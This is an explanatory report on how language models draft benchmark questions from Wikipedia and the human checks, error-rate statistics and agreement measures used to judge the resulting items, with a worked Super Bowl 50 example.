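# Writing evaluation questions with a language model from Wikipedia, and the human checks that make them trustworthy

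## What a machine-written evaluation question is, and how its quality is measured

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what AI models know. A well-known one is SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The reference answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct, is Michio Sugeno. A question and its reference answer, plus a picture if the question is about one, make up an item.

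People wrote the questions in SimpleQA, but a language model now drafts the questions for many other benchmarks. Researchers give this model, called the generator, some text or data from Wikipedia (the evidence passage) and instruct it to write a question that the passage answers. Human annotators may then check all, some or none of the drafts against written criteria. Faults that remain can matter well beyond the benchmark, because knowledge questions count toward rankings of models. For example, 3,000 open-answer knowledge questions carry 15% of the total weight in the widely followed index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

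### How a reply is marked

Comparing a reply with the reference answer letter by letter works badly because different wordings can be equally right: "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots" name the same team. Most benchmarks therefore use a second language model, the grader, to decide whether the reply matches the reference answer. The SimpleQA grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The reply "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and "I don't know" is not attempted. When Wei and colleagues read 300 marked replies themselves, they disagreed with the grader on two.

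The grader compares the reply only with the reference answer. If that answer is wrong, the grader marks correct replies wrong and gives credit to replies that repeat the error.

Even a correct reference answer can make grading unreliable if it is too rigid. For *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the SimpleQA benchmark, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for replies that the grader marked differently from one run to the next. One such reply gave 180 stars per hour where the reference answer was 200. They rewrote numeric reference answers as acceptable ranges, so any longitude between 33.7586 and 33.8022 is now accepted for Lilongwe. On the same 1,073 questions, an unchanged Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.4, up from 56.5.

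### Why Wikipedia, and why the generator gets the text

Wikipedia is free to copy and covers almost every subject. It also releases dumps, which are dated copies of the whole encyclopedia, so anyone can later check what an article contained when the questions were written. Its articles link to Wikidata, a sister database that stores facts as triples, such as a church, the relation "architect", and the architect's name.

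Wikipedia is also a fair source for testing models, because their developers almost certainly all train on it. For this reason, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) required a Wikipedia page to support every answer in its test of unaided recall. When a model fails a question, the fact was therefore probably in its training data. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists of three to ten facts, uses Wikipedia tables for similar reasons of fairness, and because a single public source avoids licensing disputes. Question writers tend to use Wikipedia even when they may use any website. It is among the sources for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's questions.

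The generator is given a source passage because models are better at reading facts than recalling them. Of the 34 models that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested, none scored above 37% without an extended reasoning phase, and every model improved greatly once it had the source page. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts in its test but often failed to retrieve them when asked. If the generator worked from memory, those failures would end up in the reference answers, and annotators would have no text to check them against.

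### How people made such questions before

The older method was to pay people to write the questions. For SQuAD, a 2016 dataset, crowd workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia and wrote questions whose answers were stretches of the text. But people who have just read the answer tend to write questions that borrow the paragraph's wording or that nobody curious would ask. Later projects separated writing the questions from answering them. For the human-written part of InfoSeek, a benchmark about pictures (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*), the writers saw an image, a description of about 15 words and the section titles of the Wikipedia article. A different group then searched the article for the answers. For SimpleQA, a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the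 question was kept only if the two answers matched.

Producing questions from templates took less work than writing each one by hand. A person writes "Who designed this building?" once, and a program pairs it with every building that has an architect listed in Wikidata. Chen and colleagues got 1.3 million items this way, compared with 8,900 from their human writers. But template questions are repetitive and can cover only relations recorded in the database. Generators could match the variety of human writing with little more work than templates require. However, a template program copies its answer from a database, while a generator composes both the question and the answer and can get the passage wrong.

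### What makes an item faulty

An item is faulty if its reference answer is wrong, not unique or out of date, or if its question is unclear or does not fit its picture. One common kind of unclear question in machine drafts makes sense only to someone who has the evidence passage, so it has its own row in the table below, where all the examples are invented.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong | "What is the capital of Australia?" Reference answer: Sydney. |
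| Not unique | "Which Scandinavian country is a monarchy?" Reference answer: Sweden. (Denmark and Norway are too.) |
| Out of date | "Who is the president of the United States?" Reference answer: Joe Biden. |
| Unclear | "How big is Lake Geneva?" Reference answer: 580. (Area, length or depth? In what unit?) |
| Dependent on unseen text | "What did the army do after the second battle?" Reference answer: It withdrew. |
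| Mismatched with its picture | A photograph of Tower Bridge, with the question "When did this cathedral open?" |

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic benchmarks, describes an item made from an article on the philosopher Salvör Nordal. The question was which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal, but that name does not appear in the article, and the reference answer named Salvör's parents. Human writers make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues found a question about the exhibition of John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce that had two right answers, because the car was on show in both 2014 and 2015.

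An item that was sound when written can become outdated. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran cite earlier work that found outdated reference answers for 24–64% of the time-sensitive items in popular datasets. The usual fix is to add dates to the question, for example by changing "Which branches does the café have?" to "Which branches opened from 2000 to 2024?".

Projects do not all count the same faults, so their published rates are hard to compare. Cheng and colleagues had raters judge whether each answer in their search test was correct, whether it was the only correct answer, and whether it would change within five years. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) had annotators fail an item if the question was unrelated to the source document or too general, or if the document did not support the answer or contradicted it. An item could pass even if it had a second correct answer outside the document. *ErrEval* (Fu,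 Wei and colleagues, 2026), a system for diagnosing generated questions, includes spelling and grammar among its error types, but a spelling mistake that leaves the meaning clear does not make an item faulty by the table's definition.

### Draft errors, rejections and residual errors

"Error rate" can mean three different percentages. The draft error rate is the share of items that are faulty before any human check. The rejection rate is the share of drafts that annotators throw out, for any reason. The residual error rate is the share of items still faulty after all checks, and it is the one that affects a model's score.

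Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts and 150 are faulty, a draft error rate of 15%. Annotators reject 250 drafts, including 130 of the faulty ones and 120 sound ones that they find dull or repetitive, so the rejection rate is 25%. Of the 750 items left, 20 are faulty, a residual error rate of 2.7%. A reader who judged the generator by the rejection rate alone would overestimate its draft error rate. The rejection rate can also be lower than the draft error rate if annotators repair faulty drafts instead of discarding them, or overlook them.

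People wrote the draft questions for ListQA, and validators discarded 10% of them and corrected another 51%, mostly for typing and phrasing. A later audit of 481 finished items found 8 faulty, a residual error rate of 1.7%. The error rate of the drafts is unknown because an unknown number of the corrections must have repaired real faults.

Wei and colleagues estimated the share of faulty questions left in SimpleQA by having a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of these were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the third person's, which left 28 faulty questions, or 2.8%. This method misses errors that all three people made, for instance by trusting the same inaccurate web page, so the figure is better read as a minimum.

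Haas and colleagues later dropped 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, about 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The share is probably this high because the team had already selected questions that leading models got wrong, and a well-informed model is often marked wrong on a faulty question. Any filter for difficulty is likely to raise the share of faulty questions in this way.

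All of these rates rest on human judgment. Fu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges tend to overrate flawed questions.

### How far to trust an audited sample

Auditors rarely recheck a whole benchmark. They check a sample, so the error rate they find depends partly on chance. If 4 of 100 randomly sampled items are faulty, the best estimate for the whole benchmark is 4%, but the true rate could easily be 2% or 8%. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such samples.

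The textbook confidence interval, the Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) repeats a long-standing warning that this interval is erratic in small samples when the rate is near 0 or 1. Fault rates are usually near 0. If an audit finds no faults in 100 items, the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the benchmark is certain to have no faults.

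The Wilson interval avoids this. It consists of every true rate that would put the observed rate within about two standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the candidate true rate instead of the observed one. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) derives the solution from a quadratic equation. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in a sample of $n$ items, with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

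$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

For 4 faults in 100 items, the centre is 5.7% and the margin is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from about 1.6% to 9.8%. Forty faults in 1,000 gives 3.0% to 5.4%, so checking ten times as many items makes the interval less than a third as wide. No faults in 100 gives 0% to 3.7%, and ListQA's 8 faults in 481 gives 0.8% to 3.2%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a comparison of interval methods for small AI evaluations, also chooses Wilson for yes-or-no outcomes.

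The interval accounts only for random sampling error. If the auditors miss half the faults, it will be built around the wrong number. The calculation also treats items as independent, which is doubtful when a single Wikipedia table can supply as many as 28 questions, as one did for ListQA.

### Whether the annotators agree

The other common measure is agreement between annotators. If two people judge the same items and often disagree on which are faulty, either the criteria are vague or at least one of them is careless. The simplest statistic, the share of items on which they agree, overstates their reliability when faults are rare. If 3% of items are faulty, an annotator who approves every item without reading it will agree with a perfect annotator 97% of the time.

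Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *RedactionBench* (2026) gives the formula for two labels, such as "faulty" and "sound":

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

With two annotators, $D_o$ is the share of items on which they differ, and $D_e$ is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all the labels differ. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to the statistic, treats 0.80 and above as evidence of reliability.

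Alpha can be low even when annotators agree on almost every item, if one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators judge 100 items, and each marks a different 3 as faulty. They agree on 94 items, so $D_o$ is 0.06. But only 6 of the 200 labels are "faulty", so $D_e$ is 0.058 and alpha is −0.03. If they still agreed on 94 items but half of all labels were "faulty", $D_e$ would be 0.50 and alpha would be 0.88.

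*Exposía* (2026), a study of how people grade academic writing, reports the same effect for errors that graders seldom mark. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore sensibly gives raw agreement alongside alpha. A low alpha can still reflect real disagreement rather than an artefact. In the first case above, the annotators did not agree on a single faulty item, which the 94% raw agreement conceals. The main difficulty is that alpha is unstable when there are so few faults. If the two annotators had agreed on two of the three items each marked as faulty, alpha would have been 0.66.

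Alpha also needs at least two people to label the same item. Each ListQA annotator wrote different questions, so Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran could not use such a statistic for the writing stage and reported the validators' decisions instead.

### Three views on how much people must do

Some benchmark builders hold that people should write the questions themselves, as ListQA's 44 annotators did. Others let a model draft the questions but want people to check each one before it enters the benchmark, which is how Cheng and colleagues made most of their search questions. Still others accept automatic generation as long as people check a sample and find a low fault rate. For example, three annotators checked the *LiveCLKTBench* items for a fifth of its entities.

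## From an encyclopedia article to a finished question, step by step

Projects that turn Wikipedia articles into test items mostly draw on the same ten steps, though many skip some and the order varies. The table applies all ten to a real passage, the opening of the article on Super Bowl 50, which was the championship game of the 2015 American football season. *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) also uses this passage as an example. According to the passage, the Denver Broncos beat the Carolina Panthers "to earn their third Super Bowl title", and the game took place at Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California, on February 7, 2016. The questions and mistakes in the table were invented for this report and don't come from any benchmark.

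| Step | The item afterwards | One way the step can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a page | The article "Super Bowl 50" | Page views alone bring in dozens of sports pages and hardly any on plants. |
| 2. Fetch the text | The opening paragraph | An editor changes the live page before anyone checks the item. |
| 3. Prompt for a question and answer | "Where did the game take place?" Answer: Levi's Stadium in Santa Clara, California | The generator asks who scored first, which the paragraph does not mention, and answers from memory. |
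| 4. Require an answer copied from the text | The answer becomes "Levi's Stadium". | "Carolina Panthers" passes as the name of the winner, because it is in the text too. |
| 5. Join two facts | "At which stadium did the team win its third title?" | Without the word "third", there are three right answers. |
| 6. Test the question without the passage | "At which stadium did the Denver Broncos win their third Super Bowl title?" | The checker has just read the paragraph and does not notice that "the team" has no name. |
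| 7. Reword the question | "Which venue hosted the game that gave Denver its third Super Bowl win?" | "Which venue hosted Denver's third Super Bowl?" asks about a 1988 game in San Diego, which Denver lost. |
| 8. Remove duplicates | Unchanged, but "Where did the Broncos earn their third Super Bowl title?" goes. | The filter also deletes the question about their second title, which has a different answer. |
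| 9. Have a second model check the item | Unchanged | The second model misreads the paragraph in the same way as the generator. |
| 10. Keep only hard items | Deleted, if the chosen models all know the answer | An item with a wrong reference answer stays, because well-informed models "fail" it. |

### Choosing pages

The choice of pages strongly affects how difficult the questions will be. AutoBencher, a system that searches for topics on which models fail, ranks articles by page views to favour subjects that many people care about. Other projects look for little-known subjects. In *WikiOriginQA*, 羽根田, 岸波 and colleagues (2026) wanted knowledge that belongs to one culture, so they compared when each of 342 language editions of Wikipedia created its article on a subject and assigned the subject to the earliest edition. They read the 224 finished Japanese items and confirmed that 202 were about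 Japanese matters. GPT-5's answer exactly matched the reference for 60% of the Japanese items whose subject also had an English article, but for only 15% of the others.

Restricting a benchmark to Wikipedia subjects probably makes models look better, relative to people, than a broader benchmark would. In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) compared models and people on Japanese quiz questions and found that models struggled more than people did when the answer had no Wikipedia entry.

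Without quotas, a benchmark also inherits the balance of topics found in Wikipedia or among its readers' interests. Quotas help only where there are enough articles. For *MultiWikiQA*, Smart (2025) aimed for 5,000 items in each of 306 languages but ended up with 1,220,757 in total, because 101 languages, including Cheyenne with 25 items, ran out of articles first.

### A dump or the live encyclopedia

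Smart took the articles from a dump dated November 1, 2023, so readers can still check the text behind each item. But items can become outdated. "Which Super Bowl has Levi's Stadium hosted?" had one right answer on that date, and has had two since the stadium hosted another in February 2026.

Live retrieval gives current text, but a page can change between drafting and checking, and nobody can repeat the run exactly. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so a project can avoid most of this problem by recording the version number of each page it fetches. A checker can then read the same text later.

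*AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods. Its program starts from a dump of Wikidata, where many facts have start and end dates. It sorts the facts about, say, a footballer's club by date and looks for a change after a chosen day, such as Lionel Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami. It then searches the revision history of the Wikipedia article for a version written after the change, and accepts that version as the evidence passage if its summary names both Messi and the new club. The questions come from templates. Annotators checked a sample and judged 96.7% of the answers to single-fact questions correct.

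### Whether an item tests memory or search

A language model learns from text collected up to a date called its training cutoff. If the evidence passage is older than the cutoff, a model that answers without help is relying on memory. If the fact is newer, the model cannot have learned it, so the item tests whether the model can find the answer by searching or by reading a supplied passage. If the model has neither search nor a passage, the only good reply is "I don't know". The same item can therefore test search in one model and memory in a successor with a later cutoff.

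However, some facts about a recent event may have been published before it happened. In 2023, the National Football League chose Levi's Stadium for the February 2026 Super Bowl, so a model trained on text from 2024 could already name the venue. Wu and colleagues make the same objection to benchmarks that simply collect new material, so they look for facts that changed. They gave the models the article, but most still did worse on facts from after their training cutoff, probably because memory had helped them with the older ones.

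Researchers often use a drop in scores after a model's training cutoff to detect overlap between a benchmark and the training data, since a model that has seen the questions or their sources should do better on older questions. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) shows that the result depends heavily on how the questions were written. A model wrote 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers spread over 26 months. Eight models did no worse on questions from papers published after their cutoffs, and scored 2.2 points higher on average. Zhang and colleagues then blanked out phrases in the abstracts of papers from the same sources and asked models to fill them in. On this task, scores fell after the cutoff, by 0.7 to 2.3 points on the researchers' own collection of papers and by 3.5 to 5.3 points on an earlier collection.

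The comparison is imperfect because the generated questions needed several steps of reasoning, while the blanks needed only a phrase. But the drop also disappeared when a model rewrote existing programming problems, and when questions were based on dated Wikipedia material. Rewriting seems to stop models from recognising a text they have seen, but it does not remove the fact from their memory, so the absence of a drop is weak evidence that a benchmark is new to them.

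### Drafting the question and the answer

Smart gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a whole article and asked for 2 to 10 questions, depending on the article's length. The answers had to be as short as possible, differ from each other and match the article's wording exactly, including capitalization. A program then searched the article for each answer and discarded any question whose answer was missing.

This verbatim check is easy to run and catches invented names and dates, but it doesn't test whether the copied words answer the question. It also rules out questions whose answer the article implies but never states, such as how many years a war lasted. In a language that inflects names, such as Icelandic, the form in the article may be ungrammatical as a reply.

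The alternative is to let the generator answer in its own words and justify the answer. Majurski and Matuszek split each document into sections, had a model list the topics worth testing in each, and asked for one question per topic. The generator also had to explain why its answer was right. This explanation was meant to make a wrong answer less likely and to give a second model something to examine, and it was not included in the benchmark.

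Joining facts makes questions harder without making the subject more obscure. With Wikidata's triples, the thing that one fact leads to becomes the starting point of the next:

$$s \xrightarrow{\ r_1\ } o_1 \xrightarrow{\ r_2\ } o_2 \longrightarrow \cdots \xrightarrow{\ r_H\ } o_H$$

Here $s$ is the first subject, each $r$ is a relation, and each $o$ is what that relation leads to. The question includes only $s$ and the relations, and the reference answer is $o_H$, the last item in the chain. In the worked example, the Broncos' third title leads to Super Bowl 50, which leads to Levi's Stadium.

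Every link in a multi-step question must have one answer and must stay true. Wu and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about the coach of Messi's team, whose answer is Gerardo Martino. Martino left Inter Miami in November 2024 while Messi was still playing there, so the link from team to coach became outdated while the link from Messi to his team was still true. Their annotators found that 97.3% of the multi-step answers were correct, slightly more than for single facts, although a 3% chance of error in each fact would make about 6% of two-fact questions faulty.

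People and models both write questions that make sense only with the passage. One of the original SQuAD questions about Super Bowl 50 is "What day was the game played on?" Majurski and Matuszek had a model rewrite it, and the new version names the game, the stadium and the city. The question now makes sense without the passage, but the added details are also clues to the answer.

Prompts usually forbid the fault. In *EvoWiki* (2024), a prompt for making training questions from Wikipedia asks for as much background as possible and only one correct answer, and tells the generator to return "None" if it cannot answer its own question. The generator may not follow these instructions, so the question needs a separate test by a tester who has not seen the passage.

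### Why projects reword the question

Without intervention, question generators stay close to their source. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor used ChatGPT to write alternatives to quiz and exam questions. ChatGPT's questions had an average similarity to the course textbook of 0.21, against 0.14 for the instructor's own. Majurski and Matuszek print a question about the French defence of Louisbourg in 1757 that repeats nearly a whole sentence of its passage, including "securing the seaward approaches to Quebec". Anyone with the passage could find the year by matching words, without understanding it.

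The paraphrase step is meant to prevent this. It matters most in reading tests, where the model is given the passage. A memory test has no passage to match, but a copied sentence can still prompt a model to complete text it has memorised, much as the blanks did for Zhang and colleagues. Rewording also varies the style, so that the questions in a benchmark don't all begin "In what year did".

Smart had the same Gemini model reword every question "as much as possible" while keeping the meaning. The model did not see the article at this stage, so it could not borrow more of the article's wording, but it also could not use the article to resolve ambiguous words. For example, given only "Which team won the football match?", it might reasonably change "football" to "soccer", which would be wrong if the question were about the Super Bowl. The program had checked the answers before this step, and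 Smart describes no check of the reworded questions against the article.

### How meaning drifts, and how to notice

Many errors come from changes to small words. *Brittlebench* (2026), a study of how minor changes to questions affect models, gives the example of deleting "of" or "to", which can leave it unclear how two quantities are related. Converting numbers can also introduce errors. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, accept "half an hour" as a replacement for "30 minutes" but reject "72 hours" for "8 days". In the worked example, changing "third Super Bowl win" to "third Super Bowl" moves the answer to another city and decade.

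The simplest safeguard is a program that checks whether a reworded question contains exactly the same numbers as the original. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) used this check on reworded mathematics problems and made the model try again if the numbers differed. The check suits arithmetic better than encyclopedia questions, because it would reject a harmless change from "Super Bowl 50" to "the fiftieth Super Bowl" and would pass the faulty question about Denver.

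Another method turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and measures the distance between the lists. Two questions that differ by one word are often very close by this measure, even when that word changes the answer. A model may also answer two close questions differently. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes rewordings that kept the meaning but changed a model's answer from correct to wrong.

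Most projects now ask a language model to judge. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) prompts the model to decide whether the two versions could replace each other in the same context and whether they carry the same assumptions. Thakur and colleagues ask whether a reader who never saw the original would arrive at the same answer, which is more directly useful for a benchmark.

Evidence on how well such judges work is mixed. For *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), five annotators reviewed 1,072 pairs of questions that an automatic check had kept as equivalent. They agreed that 96.9% of the SimpleQA pairs and 98.0% of those from another benchmark, TruthfulQA, were equivalent. In *Brittlebench*, a judge model rejected only 5 of 2,400 altered questions, but it agreed with human experts on just 94% of the cases that both had labelled. If those cases were typical, the experts would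 have rejected about 6% of the alterations, and the judge would have missed nearly all of these. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and people agreed only 54% of the time on whether one text paraphrased another, which is close to chance.

These figures may conflict less than they seem to, because a lenient judge scores high on raw agreement when nearly all rewordings are good. A better test is to mix in rewordings known to be bad, as *Brittlebench* did for its human annotators, and count how many the judge accepts.

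Even a careful judge who has the passage can miss the fault in the Denver example. The passage mentions only one game and one stadium, so Levi's Stadium seems to be the answer to "Which venue hosted Denver's third Super Bowl?" Only someone who knows about the earlier games, or looks them up, will see the problem.

Undetected changes in meaning also make it harder to measure how sensitive models are to wording. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a model write five new versions of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 34 models. Most scores fell, although the models' ranking hardly changed. They did not check the new versions by hand, so some of the fall could come from questions whose meaning changed.

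Thakur and colleagues report a larger effect. The model Phi-4 answered 80.6% of a set of general knowledge questions correctly in their original wording, but only 21.4% correctly in every wording tried. The second figure is very sensitive to bad rewordings because the study used about 20 per question on average. If 2% of rewordings had changed the correct answer unnoticed, a third of all questions with 20 rewordings would have at least one bad one. They tried other models as judges and got similar results, but did not compare the judges with people.

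### What the MultiWikiQA ratings measure

Smart used social media to have 156 volunteers, about five per language, rate finished questions in 30 of the 306 languages. Each survey had 50 randomly chosen questions. One star meant a question did not sound natural at all, two meant it sounded mostly natural but some part looked wrong, and three meant it sounded natural. The average was above two stars in all 30 languages, including Faroese, Udmurt and four others with fewer than a million native speakers.

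This is good evidence that Gemini could write readable questions in languages with little online text, which had been far from certain, but it is almost no evidence about whether the items are sound. The volunteers did not judge the reference answers, and they were told that it did not matter whether a question was unanswerable or needed context. Under these instructions, "What is the capital of Australia?" deserves three stars even if the reference answer is Sydney. A later audit of the Icelandic items did check for such faults.

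The ratings are also limited as a measure of fluency. The average could be just above two even if something looked wrong in most questions. The surveys covered about 1,500 questions, and Smart is "quite confident" that the result extends to the other 276 languages, but the surveys only got responses in languages for which volunteers came forward. Languages with very few speakers online are likely to be missing, and a model is most likely to write badly in those languages.

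### Duplicates, second opinions and difficulty

Duplicate questions arise because articles overlap and because models tend to generate similar questions. Majurski and Matuszek tried grouping similar topics by their embeddings but found little benefit, since a model listing the topics of one section seldom listed the same topic twice. The remaining repeated topics came from different sections, and Majurski and Matuszek kept them because each section led to a different question. That is reasonable as long as the questions differ. Near-copies give one fact extra weight in the score and make a benchmark seem larger than it is.

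A second model can then grade each item. Majurski and Matuszek had a model that could see the passage score the correctness of each answer from 1 to 10, and answers from reasonably large generators averaged above 9.5. In *WikiOriginQA*, GPT-5 scored each draft from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including whether the question made sense alone and whether its answer could change over time. Only drafts with full marks on all seven were kept. Of 8,000 starting subjects in eight languages, 977 (12%) yielded an item. But none of the criteria covered whether the reference answer was correct or the only correct one, and GPT-5 had also written the questions it graded.

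*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) describes a different kind of filter, which runs each question through a search program and keeps the item only if the search finds the passage from which the generator wrote it. This removes vague questions, but it may also remove well-reworded ones, because a question that shares few words with its passage is harder to match. The filter can therefore partly undo the paraphrase step.

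The hardness filter usually comes last. It is useful because a question that every model answers correctly can't separate good models from better ones. But it keeps faulty questions along with difficult ones, so human checks do more good after the filter than before it, when reviewers would spend much of their effort on questions that the filter then deletes.

### How generated questions differ from real ones

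Even sound questions can be very different from the ones people ask. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared 1,851 questions that a Google tool had generated from a university faculty's web pages with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical student question was "Session end date?" Class schedules were the subject of 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the generated ones. The search system that did best on the generated questions put the right page among its top five results for 90% of them, but for only 53% of the students' questions.

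The pattern is similar with Wikipedia. ASQA is a set of deliberately ambiguous questions with answers based on Wikipedia. One of its human-written questions is "How many state parks are there in Virginia?" One question that van Elburg and colleagues' generator produced from the same articles was which award the actor Ethan Peck won at a particular film festival in 2009. Across four datasets, two of them based on Wikipedia, question-answering systems consistently did worse on the human questions.

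But realistic questions are not always desirable in a benchmark. "Session end date?" would be a faulty item because it does not say which session. Kucia and Gawlik could not match 49% of the students' questions to any single page, often because the answer depended on live data or the student's own situation. A test of what models know needs questions with one fixed answer, and real users have no reason to write them that way. A mismatch between test questions and real ones matters more to a company that wants to know how a chatbot will serve its customers.

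DataMorgana, a tool for such companies, is meant to close the gap by specifying who is asking and how. *Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The operator describes several sets of categories in plain language, such as expert or novice, or short search query or long natural question, and gives each category a probability. For every item, the program picks a document at random, draws one category from each set and puts the descriptions into the prompt. The standard settings allow 64 combinations. One category is for questions worded very differently from the document, so that a passage about the Amazon's "average discharge" leads to a question about how much water runs through the river. This serves the same purpose as a paraphrase step, but the generator still has the passage when it chooses the wording.

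Operators can add their own types of user. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) suggests diplomats, students, workers and tourists for an embassy's chatbot. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition for question-answering systems whose organisers used seven sets of question categories and four types of user.

The method adds variety. Filice and colleagues generated 3,000 questions from Wikipedia articles with DataMorgana and another 3,000 with one fixed prompt. With the fixed prompt, 53% of the questions shared a run of four words with another question, compared with 14% for DataMorgana. But the categories are only as realistic as the operator's guess about future users, and they can lead the generator to write questions that don't suit the passage. In a smaller sample, a judge model rated 96% of the fixed-prompt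 questions as answerable from the Wikipedia passage, but only 86% of DataMorgana's.

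## The view that people should write the questions

People who write a question know what they mean to ask. If someone shortens "Denver's third Super Bowl win" to "Denver's third Super Bowl", the author can see at once that the question is now about a different game. An annotator who gets only a finished machine draft has to work out what the question was meant to ask, and the reference answer is little help because it may be wrong too.

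Checking a draft can also take almost as long as writing a question from scratch. If a question draws on four Wikipedia articles, the annotator has to read all four, decide whether the question needs each one, and look for other answers that fit. Sound drafts need the same work as faulty ones, because nobody knows in advance which are which.

### How the FRAMES team gave up on machine drafts

Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) first tried drafting questions with a language model for FRAMES, a benchmark for systems that search for documents before they answer. *Fact, Fetch, and Reason* explains that they wanted questions combining facts from several Wikipedia articles and hoped a model would be cheaper than human writers. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts from a set number of articles and asked for questions that needed all of them, made sense on their own and had a single factual answer.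 The model also had to list the fact it used from each article.

The questions were coherent, but more than 30% of the questions and answers were hallucinated. The model also struggled to write questions that strictly required more than four articles. Krishna and colleagues removed the hallucinated material by hand and gave the remaining questions to the same model, which answered only about 32% correctly. They concluded that machine drafts needed too much cleaning but that the instructions produced hard questions, so they turned the core of the prompt into a guide for human writers.

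The guide still required each question to draw on several articles and have a single answer. It banned yes-or-no questions and encouraged writers to include calculations, tables and timelines. One question asks who won the Oscar for best costume design sixteen years before Leonardo DiCaprio won best actor. The writers, whom Krishna and colleagues describe as carefully vetted experts, produced 824 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 40.8% of them correctly without the articles, so the human-written questions were not noticeably harder than the cleaned drafts.

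The trial is good evidence about one model, released in May 2024, on an unusually difficult kind of question, but weaker evidence about machine drafting in general. The prompt may also have contributed to the poor results. Its example question places the dodo, a kind of pigeon, in the heron family (Ardeidae), and this error probably didn't help the model write careful questions. The four-article limit mattered less than it seems to, because about 87% of the human-written questions need only two to four articles.

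### A later attempt with newer models

Nobody seems to have published a direct repeat of the FRAMES trial with a 2025 or 2026 model. The nearest equivalent is *HopWeaver* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a program that writes questions from pairs of Wikipedia articles without human help. A model reads a randomly chosen article and picks something mentioned in it as a link. The program searches for a second article about the link. The model then writes one question from each article and merges the two without naming the link. In one example, the link is a ligament near the diaphragm. The merged question describes where the ligament is and asks for the illness it can cause, which is in the second article. A final step accepts, edits or rejects each question.

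Shen and colleagues checked 100 questions written by QwQ-32B, a freely downloadable model, and found the reasoning correct in 92. Of the other eight, six relied on facts just outside the quoted passages, one was ambiguous, and one contained a factual mistake. They put the cost of generating 1,000 questions with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about $7.90.

HopWeaver's 8% fault rate is far below the 30% that Krishna and colleagues found, but the figures are not directly comparable because HopWeaver's questions had already passed its filters, while the FRAMES figure describes raw drafts. Nearly all of HopWeaver's questions need only two articles, the easy end of the FRAMES range. Shen and colleagues show just one example that needs three, and they relied mostly on other models to score quality. Their results suggest that machine drafting does not have to produce a 30% fault rate, but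 do not show how well newer models handle five or more articles.

### The recheck three months later

Human-written questions need maintenance too. Three months after the FRAMES questions were collected, annotators rechecked that each answer was correct and that the linked articles supported it. They removed 5.5% of the questions because their answers were no longer true.

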